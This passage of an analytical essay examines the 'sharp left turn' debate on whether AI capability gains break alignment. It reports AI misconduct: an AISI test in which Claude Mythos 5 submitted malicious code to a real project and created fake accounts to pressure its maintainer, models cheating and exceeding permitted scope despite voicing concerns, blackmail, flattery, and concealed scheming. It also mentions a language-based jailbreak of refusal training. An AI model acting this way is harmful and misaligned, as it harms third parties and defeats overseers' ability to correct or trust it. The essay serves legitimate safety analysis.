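The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for the British government. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine test of hacking ability. AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The test gave the agents access to the open internet with some safety filters switched off, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour.

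In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which its researchers replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often judged the attack harmful.

That result is an example of the gap between understanding human values and acting on them. Mythos 5 recognized the harm in a strange new situation, as Millidge would expect, but often didn't act on that understanding.

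A less alarming interpretation is that asking a model about an attack makes ethics the whole subject, while a model in the middle of a long hacking task has been working towards a technical goal for hours. People also make worse decisions at work than in an ethics seminar. But a system that makes discoveries on its own will spend most of its time on tasks, so its conduct there matters more than the opinions it gives elsewhere. The investigation can't show whether greater ability caused the problem, because it started from one incident and didn't compare the same model before and after a gain in ability.

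Other models also recognized rules without obeying them. In a separate set of hacking tests, AISI counted a model as cheating when it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Another language model read the records and flagged violations, but it may have missed some, so the counts are minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took those actions anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable.

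AISI warns that the damage from cheating could grow even if its rate stays the same, because more capable models could do more harm and hide it better. A falling rate of misbehaviour doesn't by itself mean that a stronger model is safer, since a model that cheated half as often but did ten times as much harm each time would cause five times as much harm overall.

### Newer models that misbehave less

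When AISI replayed the July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. Developers therefore seem able to reduce a bad tendency from one model to the next, which gives some support to Christiano's hope that people can fix problems as systems gradually improve.

The evidence on OpenAI's models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026 METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. But the trait scores in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) rose from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Thinking in August, and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. Willingness to accept correction, the trait that matters most to Soares's prediction, remained one of the weaker traits.

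Good results are harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested. They also come from systems that Soares would place before the turn, and he said in advance that good results from such systems would not reassure him. Apollo Research has moved its own work away from testing current models for a related reason. It wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." That is right, but it applies to bad results too. Anyone who had predicted the next Claude models' behavior from Mythos 5's would have expected more attacks than AISI found.

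The larger difficulty is that successive models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a capability gain. A new model may have more pretraining, longer reinforcement learning, better tools and new safety training, and outsiders seldom know how much of each. A falling rate of cheating could mean that the gain didn't affect the model's values, or that it damaged them and the developers repaired the damage. If the gain alone would raise cheating from 10% to 30%, and new safety training then removed nine-tenths of it, the published rate would fall to 3% and the gain would look harmless.

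The two possibilities would lead to very different results if abilities rose faster than developers could retrain a model. Developers could distinguish them by testing saved copies from every stage of a training run, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and by measuring ability and values on the same unfamiliar tasks. They could then test each copy with and without safety training, and with and without new tools. The models behind the 2026 mathematics results would have been suitable for this comparison, but OpenAI released what they had proved and not how their values had changed during training.

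## Which versions of the concern the argument from culture answers

No developer has published a test that isolates the effect of a capability gain on a model's values, so people still have to judge the sharp left turn concern partly by argument. Whether the argument from culture succeeds depends on which of four claims it is meant to answer.

- A. The precedent version: the human leap is evidence that AI will leap.
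- B. The reserve version: AI has a hidden reserve, like the one that culture released in humans, and could suddenly start to draw on it.
- C. The source-independent version: any system whose reasoning is general enough will outrun its trained values, wherever its new ability came from.
- D. The autonomous-learning version: a system that keeps building on its own discoveries will meet situations that its trained values don't cover.

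The precedent and reserve versions are about ability, while the other two are mainly about values. Soares's 2022 post contains both the precedent version and the source-independent one. The essay *Sharp Left Turn*, written to correct misreadings of that post, treats the source-independent version as the real concern. It describes the sharp left turn as a theory about what could break a system's alignment as its capabilities generalize, not just an observation that capabilities have generalized further than alignment.

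### The five premises and the four versions

The table shows whether each premise of the one-time-harvest argument, if true, would count against each version of the concern.

| Premise | A. Precedent | B. Reserve | C. Source-independent | D. Autonomous learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The human leap came from culture beginning to accumulate | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| 2. Pretraining hands that accumulation to AI | Yes | Yes | No | No, it slightly helps D |
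| 3. The gain can be taken only once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4. No reserve of similar size remains | Yes | Yes | Only on speed | Only on speed |
| 5. So there is no reason to expect a leap or a failure of values | Follows for the leap | Follows for the leap | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |

The human leap is a guide to AI only if similar causes are at work in both. Premise 1 identifies the cause in humans, and premises 2 to 4 together imply that it can't operate again in AI. All four therefore count against the precedent version, and if they are true, the human leap gives no reason to expect an AI leap. Because there is doubt about premise 1, the human leap is still weak evidence for one in AI.

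Premise 1 counts only partly against the reserve version, because it describes humans' reserve without showing whether AI has one. Premises 2 and 3 would rule out a second gain from human text, and premise 4 would rule out any other reserve as large. If all three hold, the conclusion about a leap follows, but premises 3 and 4 are the doubtful ones. Models' mathematical work in 2026 suggests that they were still getting new results from human knowledge long after pretraining, and nobody knows how many more they could get.

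The source-independent version doesn't depend on how apes became general reasoners, how AI got its present knowledge or whether it can get that knowledge twice, so premises 1 to 3 are irrelevant to it. Premise 4 affects only how soon a system might become general enough to be dangerous, so the conclusion that values won't fail doesn't follow. Similarly, if a car's brakes fail above 150 kilometres an hour, they will still fail at that speed even if the engine can't suddenly double its power and the car gets there slowly.

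The autonomous-learning version is about new knowledge, so the history in premise 1 and the limit on old knowledge in premise 3 don't count against it. Premise 2 slightly supports it, because if AI has already learned what human text contains, more of its later progress must come from its own discoveries, and discoveries create untested options. Premise 4 again affects only speed, because without a large reserve a system can advance only as fast as it can think of ideas and test them. The conclusion about values doesn't follow here either.

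People who think the argument from culture answers every version of the concern are mistaken. Pope doesn't claim that it does, and argues about values separately.

### Whether there is still a reason to single out this danger

A critic can try to extend the argument to values by putting the burden of proof on defenders of the concern. Pope does this when he asks why anyone should single out the scenario in which every alignment technique fails at the same time as a leap in generality. The techniques might instead fail earlier, much later or one at a time.

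Suppose both events are certain to happen within ten years, but their timing is unrelated. The chance that they happen in the same month is then only 1 in 120, so anyone who expects them together needs to identify a cause that connects them.

This is a serious problem for people who rely only on the analogy, but defenders do propose connections between the two events. Soares argues that a better reasoner is more likely to see the incentive to avoid shutdown, and Byrnes argues that a system's own discoveries create untested options. If either is right, the events are not independent and the figure of 1 in 120 doesn't apply. The defenders still have to show that the connection is strong.

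Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares with the 2022 post, tries to argue for the concern without relying on evolution in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives that balance one another well enough for it to succeed in training. He sees signs of such conflicting drives in today's models. Developers barely understand where the drives come from, so he thinks their fixes hide problems instead of removing them. He expects the balance to break as an AI finds new and better options.

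Bensinger's argument gives a reason to expect values to fail, but not to expect a sudden increase in generality. It also depends on what today's models are like, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI's experiment with conversations about health made a model behave better in unrelated fields, which would be surprising if its drives were only unconnected local habits.

Pope's point about data extends his case to values better. If an AI can't become much better in a new field without data from that field, developers who want a system to master bioengineering will have to give it a lot of biological data, and they can include examples of good conduct in biology. The system's good values could then extend to each new field along with its abilities.

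In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes points out that the same scientific method works in seventeenth-century physics and in modern biotechnology. A physicist who moves into biology has to learn about cells, so Pope is right that she needs new facts, but she already knows how to turn facts into discoveries.

Data that widen a system's abilities may do nothing for its values. A million gene sequences could help a system learn to alter a virus, but they contain nothing about whether it should. Textbooks and conversations often teach both abilities and values, while readings from an automated laboratory mostly don't. A system that runs its own experiments could also enter a new field before its developers had thought about how it should behave there. So Pope's point is reassuring while people supply the data, but much less so once the system collects its own.

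### Whether values could fail without a sudden leap

Soares predicts that alignment will fail "in the same stroke" as capabilities leap forward. Byrnes thinks the change to AI that can keep learning on its own could take a couple of years, but he expects people to waste that time.

Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book started a long argument about whether the danger depends on how fast AI progresses. They warn that an AI's alignment has to work the first time the AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Clara Collier replied in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that people will get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky said his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and Collier disagreed.

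Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off like a tool but which also can't take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in the same middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. The philosopher Will MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, adds that each generation of AI could help people align a slightly more capable one.

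The defenders answer that smooth progress can still end in a test that people can't repeat. Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but how the general behaves while a coup would fail is a poor guide to how he will behave once one would succeed. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials), the alignment researcher Max Harms gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. People have learned a lot from flying spacecraft, but they might still get only one chance to deflect it. Harms thinks work on today's models is useful but not enough.

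A comment under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes a stage when people can learn from their failures from a later stage when a failure kills them. It argues that moving gradually from one to the other doesn't remove the need for methods that work in both.

Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. People often conflate this with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, which he rejects. How much they can learn depends on whether flaws become visible early.

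Suppose developers check a system's values once a month, and each check has a 10% chance of exposing a flaw. If the system takes two years to become dangerous, they can make 24 checks, and the probability that at least one exposes the flaw is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 0.92. If it becomes dangerous within a month, they can make only one check, and the probability is 0.10. Slow progress therefore makes them much more likely to find the flaw. But if the flaw can't show until the system passes some threshold of ability, extra checks before the threshold don't help. The figure of 0.92 also assumes that the checks are independent, and repeating a test with the same blind spot 24 times is little more likely to expose the flaw than running it once.

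A clean record is still somewhat reassuring. Suppose the system is equally likely to have no flaw, a flaw that the monthly checks can expose, or a flaw that they cannot. After 24 clean checks, the probability of a flaw falls from 67% to 52%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from flaws that the checks cannot expose.

A flaw can stay hidden because the system conceals it, as the general might, or because the system doesn't yet have the option that would reveal it. Harms adds that a model too weak to take over might never think about doing so, since thinking about it wouldn't help. The first dangerous AI could therefore be the first to scheme seriously, though he calls this a hard question and says it might not be the first.

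Other flaws do show early. Models in 2026 broke promises to please a grader and attacked a real software project, long before any of them could have taken over the world. In the autonomous-learning version, many failures should also start small. For example, the hospital's AI would probably discover the longer referral form before anything disastrous.

Developers who find a flaw may still fail to repair it. If the ruler could read the general's mind, he might catch him wondering whether a coup would succeed and train him to stop. As Bensinger points out, this training would have to keep working when a coup really could succeed. A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes an example from the book in which a repair covered less than its makers hoped. AI companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around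 the training by asking in Portuguese. But this mistake killed nobody, and developers could learn from it.

Collier and her critics also disagreed about Sable, the fictional AI that takes over in the book. She argued that if Sable only does more intensely what earlier models did, then what people learned from containing those models should help them contain Sable. If Sable is fundamentally new, she said, the book has assumed the discontinuity its authors say they don't need. One commenter replied that earlier versions of Sable had probably had the same thoughts but weren't clever enough to act on them. That makes the story more continuous, but it also means the developers had a warning.

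In the same discussion, Collier said she thinks gradual progress gives us a good chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. She is right that anyone who claims failure is nearly certain therefore has to argue for a discontinuity. The source-independent and autonomous-learning versions can describe a serious risk without a sudden leap, but a defender who claims near-certainty has to show that early failures will be missing, misleading or ignored.

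People do ignore warning signs. A commenter under *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* mentions the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather stopped rubber seals in a booster from working. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, but managers launched anyway.

### What would count against the concern

Defenders who give up the human precedent and don't insist on a sudden leap may seem to have made their prediction impossible to refute. Barnett and colleagues bring this charge against the book. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but none that anyone can test on earlier ones. They think it would be unreasonable to demand evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence.

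They compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everybody. The cookies are consistent with such a plot, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence. The comparison is a fair warning that evidence can be consistent with a claim without supporting it. It is less helpful for estimating probabilities, because people have long experience of coworkers who could have poisoned them and didn't, but no experience of AI that could overpower humanity.

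Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's examples of alien drives in today's models, such as blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and flattery. They argue that these are human vices, so the examples are evidence of human-like drives instead. That is a good reply to the claim that AI will be alien, but it doesn't affect the source-independent version of the concern, which requires only that a system's values differ from the intended ones. That version would still cover a very capable system with a human willingness to blackmail people.

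Soares anticipated the charge in 2022, which is partly why he listed in advance some results that wouldn't reassure him. He also predicted that AI systems would do better on various measures of alignment before the turn, and thought this would create a false sense of security.

OpenAI's models scored better on such measures between 2025 and 2026, so this prediction has held so far. But people who expect alignment to carry over would have predicted the same improvement, so it doesn't favour either side.

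Soares is much vaguer about what would change his mind. His one definite example is a full superintelligence that arrives without a sharp left turn, and he admits that this would come too late to be useful.

Driving ten-tonne lorries over a bridge can't refute an engineer who says it will collapse under a hundred tonnes. But an engineer who understands the bridge should be able to predict how far it will bend under ten. Barnett and colleagues reasonably ask for this kind of prediction.

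Dropping the evidence from evolution makes such predictions easier to produce. Nobody can rerun human history, but a theory about how training corrects beliefs while leaving goals undetermined applies to every model that developers train. If the source-independent version is right, gains in capability should tend to make good conduct carry over less well to unfamiliar tasks, unless developers prevent this. They could test for the effect by improving copies of a model in several ways, with no extra safety training.

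Suppose the source-independent version implies a 70% chance that good conduct deteriorates in such an experiment, and its rival implies a 20% chance. If conduct doesn't deteriorate, the odds in favour of the source-independent version are multiplied by 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 0.375. Someone who started at 50% would be at about 5% after three independent results of this kind. The most informative experiments would test whether a model accepts shutdown and correction in situations it believes are real, because Soares expects the pressure to be greatest there. Reliable methods of reading a network's goals from its internal structure would help even more, since they might find flaws that never show in behaviour.

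Some defenders will reply that the flaw can't appear before the threshold. They would then expect good results up to that point whether or not their theory is true, so those results shouldn't change their minds. They might be right, but good results can't support their theory either. If bad results are also unlikely before the threshold, their confidence has to come almost entirely from theoretical arguments.

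The autonomous-learning version is harder to test. Byrnes told a commenter that observing today's models can't settle it, because the transition he has in mind hasn't started. Developers could still test it on a small scale by letting a system update its own weights and build on its own discoveries for several months in a closed environment, without correcting its values. They could then see how it treated options that hadn't existed at the start. If the system stopped improving, as Pope expects in most subjects, the experiment would reveal little about its values, though the danger would look more distant. If it went far beyond its starting knowledge and still acted as its developers intended, that would count against the autonomous-learning version. The hospital's AI would pass if it discovered that a longer form drives patients away and left the form alone.
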